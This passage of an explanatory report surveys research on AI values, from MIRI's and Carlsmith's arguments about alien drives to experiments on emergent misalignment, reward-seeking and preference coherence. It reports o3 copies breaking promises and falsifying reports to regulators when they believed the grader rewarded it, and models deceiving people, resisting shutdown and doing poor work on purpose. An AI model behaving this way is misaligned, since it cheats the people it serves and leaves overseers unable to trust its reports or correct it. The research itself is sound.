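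Another program, meant to diagnose pneumonia, learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Developers can correct such mistakes by training on levels with the coin in other places, or on X-rays from other hospitals, but only if they first think to vary those things.

### Whether the learned values would be alien

Yudkowsky and Soares expect many mismatches like this in a superintelligence, and they think the result would kill everyone. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes modern AIs as "grown" and not designed. Engineers choose the learning procedure but don't understand the machinery it produces. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food.

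The review *And it was surprisingly good* recounts a thought experiment from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which aliens study early humans and try to predict what we will like. The aliens could work out that we would crave fat, sugar and salt, but they would have no reason to predict ice cream, since bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits the description at least as well. Similarly, developers who knew every detail of an AI's training might know roughly what it would be drawn to, but have no idea what it would make once it could make exactly what it liked.

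The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, replied to the book in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He summarises its argument roughly as follows:

1. Present methods give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn reward in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that humans would find worthless.
3. A superintelligence would be able to take over and get what it most wanted.

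Carlsmith is unsure whether training would give AI models strange drives. Evolution could not have aimed our ancestors directly at spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene, but a language model learns what people mean by honesty before developers start to reward it for being honest. The model may know what honesty is without caring about it, but a concept it already has is more likely to become part of its motives. Carlsmith also points out that when models misbehaved, they mostly did so for reasons people could recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding being switched off. He complains that pessimists treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence but ignore the many cases of good behaviour.

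Carlsmith's main reply is that strange values need not be dangerous. Image-recognition programs don't identify cats quite as we do, and altered pictures that would fool no human can fool them, but they still sort most new photographs correctly. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some other cases. Whether this matters depends on which cases. Permitting false statements to auditors could do a company serious harm, but nobody will mind if schmonesty permits them only in the dialogue of a play. If we know only that the AI's concept isn't exactly ours, we can't tell whether the difference is harmful.

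Carlsmith thinks the argument for disaster depends on giving an AI long-term goals and letting it pursue them as hard as it can. Small errors in those goals then matter. A program with a slightly wrong concept of a cat can still sort holiday photographs, but if it searched for the most cat-like picture possible, it might find one that no person would recognise as a cat. He would prefer AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Following a rule against seizing power is more like sorting than searching for an extreme, since the AI only has to recognise and reject forbidden actions.

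He admits this leaves serious problems. An AI with an ambitious task might find a harmful plan that broke none of its rules, or might break them because it cared more about the result. Some AIs might behave well only because they were waiting for a better opportunity. MIRI compares testing for this to trying to find out whether someone would abuse real power by watching them hold power in a board game.

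Carlsmith has the stronger argument about imperfection, because a flaw in an AI's values won't necessarily appear where it would be dangerous. MIRI has a good reply about evidence, because developers can't safely test the dangerous cases. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Carlsmith is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human machines from taking power.

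### What six thousand pieces of bad code taught

Experiments on actual models have produced a result that the coin and ice cream examples would not lead one to expect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of programming help. In each example, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained no opinions about politics, people or AI.

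The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. They classed about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. In some, the model praised tyrants, and in others it recommended that AIs enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The altered model gave misaligned answers less often on a wider set of questions, and it still answered normally most of the time.

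In another version of the experiment, the assistant supplied the same faulty code, but the user had asked for it, explaining that it was for a class on computer security. That training didn't produce the villainous answers, so bad code alone can't have been enough to change the model's wider conduct. The kind of assistant that would write the code seems to have mattered. An assistant that hides faults in its code from a user is probably dishonest about other things, whereas one that writes faulty code for a class probably isn't.

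Researchers at OpenAI later looked inside models that had changed in this way. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of internal activity that was associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text and that grew stronger in the altered models. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage. (Whether stories about AI itself have a similar influence is a separate question.)

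The effect can also start without anyone choosing bad examples. Some models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning, such as by rigging a test to pass when the program doesn't work. Højmark and colleagues cite several studies in which training that rewarded open cheating made models behave worse in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is allowed partly helps. The model still learns to cheat, but it doesn't learn that it is the sort of model that deceives people. Højmark and colleagues note that other unwanted habits can still spread.

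These results count against Heylighen's claim that knowledge and values can't be separated in a language model. Six thousand examples are very few compared with trillions of words, so the altered GPT-4o presumably kept nearly all its knowledge. Both versions had also been trained on the same condemnations of tyranny.

But the results don't fit the picture of alien drives very well either. The model that learned to hide security holes began to sound like a human villain and took on several of a villain's opinions together. This suggests that models absorb values from text in groups, so a developer who changes one value may change others. The groups are familiar because people wrote the text. That familiarity makes the change easier to understand afterwards, though it didn't help the researchers predict it.

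### Working for the grader

Developers can move the coin to find out whether a program's only goal is to run to the right. They would find it much harder to catch a program whose goal was to please whatever was scoring it, because it would collect the coin wherever they put it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this disposition reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model acts on some idea of what its grader rewards. The grader is typically the automatic process that scores the model's work.

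A model that writes honest reports might care about honesty, or it might have learned that the grader rewards honesty. The reports would look the same in either case. Højmark and colleagues separated the two possibilities by changing what models believed about the grader. When a model believes the grader now rewards something else, it should stay honest if it cares about honesty and change its behavior if it cares about the reward.

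The researchers used another model to write sets of about 4,600 invented documents describing the grader's preferences, including news articles, manuals and meeting transcripts. They then trained the model under test to predict these documents, so that it would absorb their claims much as it had absorbed other facts. They did this rather than simply describe the preferences in a prompt because a capable model might recognise a test. Most of the invented preferences concerned harmless points of programming style. In one transcript, OpenAI's leaders say that double quotation marks reflect the company's core values.

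Each model learned two opposing claims at once, for example that the grader liked single quotation marks and that users liked double ones. If it had learned only the grader's preference, a helpful model might have assumed that users shared it. The researchers then trained another copy on documents that swapped the preferences, and compared how the two copies wrote code. To check the method, they built one model to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. Højmark and colleagues attributed this result mainly to the model itself, which had learned its intended behaviour less well than the other two.

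They then tested four copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning. This training aimed at ability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. When two of those other parties disagreed, the copies' choices changed comparatively little during training. The shift toward the grader was clear on some tasks, but the evidence was mixed on others.

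A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing its task. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other set reversed this. The copies broke their promise at these rates:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
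|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader wanted the task finished multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy. In the late copy, it raised the rate of broken promises from 9% to 87%, which multiplied the odds by about 68. In one example, the late copy recalled that the leaders wanted honesty, reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, and decided to make the promise and break it. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

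The 9% is less reassuring than it looks. When the copies thought honesty would benefit them, the late one kept its word more often than the early one, so anyone who tested only under those conditions would have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The researchers also examined models that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

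These findings don't describe the o3 that the public used, which had been through safety training. The invented documents may also have had side effects. Both sets made the early copy break fewer promises, perhaps because both discussed honesty so much. The method also can't show whether reward-seeking is a final goal or an instrumental one, that is, whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from changing it. In either case it is an unintended value, and an unusually hard one to train away, because training has nothing to correct when a model accurately guesses what the grader will reward.

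### Why varied training might make this worse

Developers usually broaden a model's training to stop it from learning narrow tricks. Suppose they have enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, the model gets 1,000 attempts to practise a trick that works on only one kind. With 1,000 kinds, it gets ten. But it can practise working out what each grader rewards on all 10,000 attempts, however many kinds of task there are. More variety therefore discourages narrow tricks and favours pleasing the grader. It also favours sincerely trying to do what people want, if graders reliably reward that.

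*Physics of RL*, an online post, presents a simplified mathematical model in which varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if the network very rarely thinks about reward at the start. The rarer such thoughts are at the start, the more varied the training has to be.

The o3 results fit this prediction but don't test it, because they compare stages of a single training run, not runs with more and less varied tasks. To test it properly, researchers would train two otherwise identical models, one on ten kinds of task and the other on 1,000, then apply the method with the invented documents to both.

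A model's habits before the rewards begin may matter as much as the rewards. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes one reason, which is that training has more chances to reinforce habits that are already common. Suppose a model can solve a problem honestly or by guessing what the grader will check, and both methods score equally well. If it works honestly in 90 attempts out of 100, training has nine times as many chances to reinforce honest work as guessing, and honest work can become even more common. A model that started with the opposite habits could end up with the opposite character after the same rewards. This gives Heylighen's point about text a more modest and more plausible form. The values a model absorbs from text may not last by themselves, but they can influence which of several highly rewarded habits it settles into.

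### Misbehaviour with a moral motive

Some unplanned values are neither selfish nor malicious. Models have deceived people, resisted being switched off and deliberately done poor work. Carlsmith notes that they sometimes did so in pursuit of goals such as being helpful or harmless.

A model that did poor work because it thought a project was harmful would be like an employee who disapproves of a project and works on it half-heartedly instead of objecting. Its developers might be glad that it had scruples, but they would presumably prefer that it refuse openly.

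This case challenges the hope that absorbing human ethics will make a model safe. The motive would be the kind of moral motive that Heylighen expects models to pick up from human writing. But people also write, often admiringly, about quietly sabotaging work they disapprove of. A model can learn moral values from us and act on them in a task where its developers didn't expect it to, in a way they can't see.

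### What developers ask of their models

AI companies have begun to publish long descriptions of the character they want their models to have. The descriptions differ on to what extent a model should have values of its own.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. The company writes that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, and it explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them. It wants Claude to examine the values in the document and hold them as its own, so it is aiming for what this report earlier called endorsed values. Anthropic answers the worry that a trained value can't be one's own by saying that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It also says that it wants to know if Claude disagrees with the document after real reflection, and that Claude may one day understand ethics better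 than its makers do.

For now, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, even where its wider ethical judgement favours doing so, because training might have given it mistaken values without anyone noticing, including Claude. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it. A few prohibitions, such as never helping to make biological weapons, are meant to hold however persuasive an argument against them seems.

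In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Within limits that OpenAI sets, and under human oversight, a model should serve what people value, and it should ordinarily treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is. In a 2025 version, OpenAI had told models not to adopt additional goals, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves.

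The two approaches would often lead to the same conduct. If a charity asked a model to write an appeal about an invented famine, both companies would want it to refuse, and both count honesty among the model's values. They differ more over where a change of values should come from. Suppose a model concludes, after much thought, that people are badly wrong about how to treat fish. Neither company wants it to act on that conclusion on its own initiative. In its document, Anthropic invites the model to say what it has concluded and leaves open the possibility that the company will learn from it. Under OpenAI's approach, the model could presumably give the same opinion if asked, but it would decide what to work towards based on what people value rather than on its own conclusion.

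OpenAI has nevertheless moved some way towards Anthropic's method. It retired much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, and it is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter. A model that understands the reason for a rule can use that reason in cases the rule's author didn't foresee, where merely obeying the rule may fail. But a model can understand a reason without being motivated by it, just as a person can understand why they should help strangers and still not do so.

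Anthropic acknowledges that training Claude on its constitution shapes Claude's endorsement of the document, so the company doesn't treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right. The work on reward-seeking gives another reason to doubt a model's endorsement, because a model that cared only about its grader would endorse any constitution it thought the grader liked.

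## Whether more capable models have more coherent and more similar values

A model's approval of its own constitution is weak evidence of what it values, so researchers also study what models choose. If more capable models chose more consistently, as if they had worked out what they wanted, that would support the idea that intelligence produces values. So would greater agreement among them, which we would expect if they were all discovering the same moral truth.

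### Measuring values with forced choices

The usual method is to make a model choose between pairs of states of the world, thousands of times. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers showed a model two descriptions at a time and told it to reply only with the letter of the one it preferred. Some models favour whichever option comes first, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers.

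They then fitted a utility function to the choices. Because a model's answers vary, they gave each outcome a bell curve and not a single number. The curve's mean (μ) represents how much the model likes the outcome, and its variance (σ<sup>2</sup>) represents how much that liking varies from one question to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>))

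where Φ converts a number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%. Suppose the parrot has a mean of 2, a kayak has a mean of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5. The means differ by 1, and the square root of 0.5 + 0.5 is also 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If they also predict choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model is behaving as though it has a ranking.

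No utility function can fit preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a model prefers the parrot to the kayak, the kayak to a bicycle, and the bicycle to the parrot. If it owns the bicycle and will pay £1 to swap what it has for anything it likes better, a dealer can give it the kayak, then the parrot, then the bicycle again, leaving it £3 poorer with the bicycle it started with.

Three options make three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Two of the eight are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

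### Fewer cycles in more capable models

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Preference cycles became much rarer as scores rose, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples of options in the largest models. The fitted utility functions also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

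Consistent values can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to give lower rankings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles goal-content integrity, but the models were only ranking descriptions. The researchers say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

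Choosing a description also has no consequences for the model. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) therefore made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model picked one of two questions and then answered it. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67.

Part of this trend came from weaker models that tended to pick an option because of its position. Since the order was random, their choices were partly random, and random choices produce cycles. When the researchers left out the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a version based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. In another experiment, where models chose between professional tasks from 44 occupations, the correlation without the most biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.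 Choosing by position is itself incoherent, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a model that learns to ignore the order of the options hasn't necessarily worked out what it values.

Some of the preferences they found look like unintended values. Given a choice between a task and a version twice as long, models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as alphabetical sorting, than for creative work, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. A company has no obvious reason to want this preference in its product.

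### Making an option better

A model's preferences can be free of cycles within a fixed list of options but form a cycle when one of the options changes, so a test that uses only the original list would miss the cycle. Suppose a model prefers a comfortable retirement to a pay rise for teachers, and a very comfortable retirement to a comfortable one. It should then prefer the very comfortable retirement to the pay rise. If it chooses the pay rise instead, its preferences form a cycle.

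Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for such cases. They took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write six variations of each, making ladders of seven versions from worst to best. They had the model choose between each version and each of the same 30 outside statements, 20 times per pair. A ladder passed against an outside statement if the model chose each version at least as often as the one just below it. The table gives the percentage of passes when the model could and could not reason in writing before it answered.

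| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (middle) | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning raised the scores of every size of GPT-5.4 but lowered the score of GLM-4.5-Hybrid. Larger models didn't consistently score higher. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest both with and without reasoning, and the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the largest GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones might make their values more coherent, but they didn't test this.

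The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of the six steps right, and the steps were independent, it would pass 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74%, of the time, which is roughly what GPT-5.4 Mini scored with reasoning. By the same calculation, the largest model's score of 58.6% means it got about 91% of steps right. The two models do differ, but the gap per step is smaller than the gap between their scores.

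A model can also pass the test by ignoring the details of the options. It would pass if it chose the retirement over the pay rise every time, however comfortable the retirement was. This might be reasonable, since some outcomes are better than others whatever the details, but it tells us little about how the model's values fit together. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, yet its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure of any model. Reasoning also made such trends less common in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. Some of the gain from reasoning may therefore have come from models giving the same answer whatever the details.

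### Changing the setting or the wording

People may state different priorities in a job interview than in a pub. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices between outcomes, both when the model was writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video diary and when it had no writing task.

The models' broad ranking of 50 outcomes barely changed across the five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes moved up or down significantly between at least two settings. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more, and for the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in any of six of the seven world regions. It did so for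 two regions when writing a video diary and for none in the other three settings.

Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to its setting and Llama-3.1-8B the least, the opposite of what we would expect if a model's values became more fixed as it became more capable. But a more capable model may also be better at guessing what a Reddit post usually sounds like, so what it writes could change with the setting even if its values don't. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their study doesn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

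*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) examined moral advice that models gave in their own words. In one of its four scenarios, a dying woman with dementia keeps asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the shop. The researchers asked about each scenario using three wordings for each of three ethical outlooks, translated the answers into formal logic, and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. Seven of nine pairs (78%) conflicted in the dementia scenario when the wordings were based on duty. Across all four scenarios, the average was 25% for wordings based on duty and 22% for those based on consequences.

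These figures probably exaggerate the problem. One of the duty-based wordings called the lie a violation of the universal duty to tell the truth, while another criticised truth-telling for putting a rule above the protection of a vulnerable person, so the wordings pushed the model in opposite directions. In one supposed conflict, the model's first answer was that it depended on motives and consequences, and its second was that it depended on weighing honesty against harm, but most people could accept both. Nokhiz and colleagues also tested only three fairly small models, so their results can't show whether capability helps.

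The studies of coherence disagree partly because they changed different things.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What counted as inconsistent | Whether capability helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | Which outcomes they paired | A cycle | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | Which tasks they paired | A cycle | Yes for questions, unclear for professional tasks |
| Ajayi and colleagues | How good one outcome was | Choosing a better version less often | Not reliably |
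| Trhlik and colleagues | The model's writing task | A change in ranking or trading rate | No sign of it |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | The wording of a moral question | Contradictory answers | Not tested |

More capable models seem to have a more stable overall ranking of good things, with peace above parrots, for example, but no fixed rate for trading one against another. Being coherent also doesn't make a system more likely to have any particular values, since the factory planner from the discussion of orthogonality was perfectly coherent whether it was counting patients or paperclips.

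### Whether models agree with each other

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utility functions became more alike as capability rose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) later found even closer agreement, using 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. In one, a separated parent complains that the other parent is taking their son to meet a new partner without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted about all such plans and proposing a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. Each option represents one of ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as power, security or benevolence.

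The researchers tested five models from American companies and five from Chinese ones, and counted how often each model chose each value. These counts correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models.

The models may still have given different answers. Suppose two models each choose the kind option in 50 of 100 questions and the cautious option in the rest. Their profiles match perfectly, even if one model was kind exactly where the other was cautious. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, a Chinese model, wrote all the options, and some may have been better advice than others, so models could choose the same options without sharing deeper values.

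People's profiles differed much more than the models' did, with correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of the difference is due to chance, because each person answered only about 107 of the questions, while most models answered all 15,000 in several wordings. Huang and colleagues also averaged the profiles of the 47 people and, separately, those of the ten models, and the two averages correlated at 0.99. The models' shared priorities were therefore close to those of the average American participant.

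The researchers also gave the models a standard questionnaire that asks how well short descriptions of people's values fit the respondent. The models' answers correlated only weakly (0.32) with the values they chose in the Reddit scenarios. People also show this gap between stated and enacted values, with a correlation of 0.41, but it is still a good reason not to take a model's description of its own values at face value.

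Agreement also depends on what the models are doing. In Wang and colleagues' study, two models' preferences typically had a correlation of about 0.79 for kinds of question, but only 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks. When the models could write about anything, a labelling model classified 84% of their essays as contemplative. Their interests differed more once they could search the web and run programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

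### Closer to people or further away

If models are becoming more alike, they could be moving towards human values or away from them. Two studies appear to have found opposite results.

*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenarios, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company did last year. On average, the models judged cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on freedom more harshly than a representative sample of Americans did. They were more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and acts that many people find disgusting. For nearly every AI company, the more capable models were further from the human average than the less capable ones.

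As the models improved, their values mostly shifted in the same direction, with less weight on loyalty and authority and more on care, fairness and liberty. They could therefore have moved away from the average American's values while staying close to each other's. Models from the same company also tended to have similar values, which suggests that each company's training matters, though Kirgis couldn't test this directly.

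Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, found that larger models' preferences were closer to human ones. The study used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from around the world decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Takemoto put thousands of similar dilemmas to 75 model versions and calculated how much each of nine factors, such as the number of people at risk or their ages, affected each model's choices. He then measured how far these nine numbers were from the human ones.

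The distance was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, a model's adjustable settings, raised to the power −0.10. Ten times as many parameters therefore reduces the distance by about 21%, and halving it would take about 1,000 times as many. Size explained about half of the variation in distance across models, though Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size for the proprietary models.

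The two studies can both be right because they used different moral questions and compared the models with different groups of people. Models could share the common view that a car should spare more lives and still give less weight than most Americans do to loyalty to an employer. The distance may also have fallen because the models' answers became more consistent. A model that chose at random would give no weight to any of the nine factors, so it would differ from people on every factor that matters to them. If its answers became less random and leaned even roughly the way people's do, it would move closer to them without having learned anything new about ethics. Takemoto says these results can't distinguish convergence on a shared moral outlook from greater consistency.

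### Whether capable models hold on to their moral judgements

We would expect a mind that had discovered moral truth to be hard to talk out of it. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then repeated each question, adding without explanation that experts or most respondents favoured one answer.

On factual questions, models with higher factual accuracy were less likely to abandon a correct answer under misleading pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.78. On moral questions, there was almost no correlation (+0.03). Under strong pressure, GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its correct moral answers, slightly more than the far smaller Llama-3.2-1B, which abandoned 11.5%. When asked to reason briefly first, GPT-4o abandoned 34.1%.

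The word "correct" is doubtful here, however. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, and GPT-4o matched it 48.6% of the time. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, pushes towards and away from the key are both pushes towards an arbitrary answer, and the model should follow them about equally often. Kim and Flanigan found this pattern and concluded that the models couldn't tell helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure, but the answer key could also have produced it. This problem has less effect on the finding that more capable models weren't harder to push. To learn whether models give up moral views they actually hold, researchers would need questions that the models answer reliably without pressure.

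### Which models the results cover

These studies cover several generations of models.

| Study | Models tested | Some of the most capable |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 23 | GPT-4o |
| Kirgis | 21 | GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 |
| Takemoto | 75 versions | DeepSeek V3.2 and proprietary GPT and Claude models |
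| Kim and Flanigan | 9 | GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-70B |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Trhlik and colleagues | 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Nokhiz and colleagues | 3 | GPT-OSS-20B |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. The trends may have continued in those models, but these studies can't tell us.

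### Why models might agree

If agreement does grow with capability, it could have at least three causes. The models may have learned from similar text. Their developers may have given them similar later training, since most companies want an assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. Or the models may have discovered something true about morality. Moral realists would be most interested in the last possibility, but all three would produce similar results in most of the studies above.

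Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models have similar values because they are trained on much of the same text. Kirgis's clusters point towards later training, because companies probably differ more in how they train their assistants than in which public web pages they use. Comparing American and Chinese models doesn't show which explanation is right, since both groups may have been trained on many of the same pages and had similar later training.

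Models also agree where there is probably no objective truth to discover. The 20 models in Wang and colleagues' study tended to rank real-estate tasks near the bottom, and many wrote their free essays about memory or attention. If shared training can produce this agreement, it can also produce agreement about moral values such as kindness. Models might still discover moral truths, but their agreement alone is little evidence that they have.

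Comparing a model before and after its later training would help, but most companies don't release the earlier version. Ajayi and colleagues could compare both versions of one model, GLM-4.5. The earlier version passed 10.1% of their ladder tests, and the finished hybrid version passed 79.5% without reasoning. Later training may therefore make a model's preferences much more orderly. But the researchers calculated the earlier version's choices from its internal probabilities, while they counted the finished model's actual answers. Tiny dips in probability that might never have changed an answer could have made the earlier version look less coherent than it was.

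### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training new models on text with different moral outlooks. They would prepare two large collections with the same science, history and practical information. Of the writers who discuss breaking a promise to help a stranger, 80% would approve in collection A and 20% in collection B. The researchers would train small and large models on each collection, then train some models from each group further to favour breaking such promises and others to favour keeping them.

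They would measure how often each model chose to break the promise, both before and after the later training. If one explanation were entirely right, the large models might give results like these:

| Explanation | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Shared text | 80% with A, 20% with B | Still about 80% with A and 20% with B |
| Later training | 80% with A, 20% with B | About 90% or 10%, depending on the later training |
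| Discovery | About the same with A and B | Still about the same, whichever later training they had |

The most important comparison would be between small models and large ones. If the small models each reflected their own training text but larger ones moved steadily towards the same answer, greater capability would be bringing them together despite the differences in text. That would be much better evidence for discovery than agreement among today's models, and the evidence would be stronger still if the large models resisted later training that favoured the opposite answer. In practice, a mixture of the three explanations is more likely than any one alone.

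Convergence still wouldn't prove that there are moral truths. Both collections might record that people who break promises lose friends, and a capable model could infer that keeping promises is useful. The researchers should therefore include questions where treating others well brings no obvious advantage, such as how much the suffering of fish matters. They should also offer choices with real consequences, as Wang and colleagues did, because a model could work out what morality requires and still choose something else.

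The full experiment would be expensive, and it would be hard to remove moral opinions from history without removing much of the history. A cheaper version could take several sizes of an existing model, as they were before later training, and train copies of each size towards opposite values. This wouldn't remove the influence of shared text, but it would show whether larger models are harder to push towards some values than others.

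## How stories of machine minds affect the public and the models

Language models may have similar values partly because they learned from the same text, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. People grow up with these stories too. The stories could therefore influence both what the public expects of a superintelligence and how a language model behaves once its developers have told it that it is an AI.

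### Whether people expect AI to have its own goals

Pollsters rarely ask whether AI will form goals of its own, and usually ask about related issues such as human control or the risk of extinction. In a California Insider survey of its readers, 76% agreed that advanced AI systems will develop objectives that humans haven't explicitly specified, and only about 11% thought that humans could keep control of increasingly advanced systems. These were readers of one outlet, so the figures don't measure public opinion. People can also agree that AI will develop such objectives for very different reasons. An engineer who knows about the program that ran past the coin would agree, and so would someone who expects computers to come to resent their owners.

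Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a more representative poll of 353 American adults from September 2025. Asked whether their main AI assistant has intentions, 37% said it probably or definitely does, 47% said it probably or definitely doesn't, and the rest weren't sure. The margin of error is 6.8 percentage points, so the gap between the two groups could be due to chance.

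*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey on the future of AI that was sent to a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden. Between June and October 2024, 1,026 of them responded. About 34% thought that AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28% thought that it would lead to computers or robots that could do every type of job as well as humans. At least one person in twenty therefore seems to have expected an uncontrollable superintelligence but not a machine that could do all human jobs. These views can be consistent, since a machine could be very good at strategy and still be bad at a job such as hairdressing. But some people may imagine the uncontrollable machine as a separate kind of thing, as films tend to show it, rather than as a later version of the machines they use at work.

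Many of the Swedes who feared uncontrollable superintelligence also had high hopes for AI. Fors Connolly and colleagues identified an ambivalent group, about 42% of respondents, in which roughly 65% expected such a system and 81% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

People also seem to connect danger with consciousness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), members of the public leaned towards agreeing that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it (an average of 0.76 on a scale that apparently ran from −2 to 2). They were close to neutral on whether such systems could behave more morally towards us (0.16). This fits the many stories in which a machine becomes conscious and then wants power. However, the paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous without subjective experience.

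### How the question changes the answer

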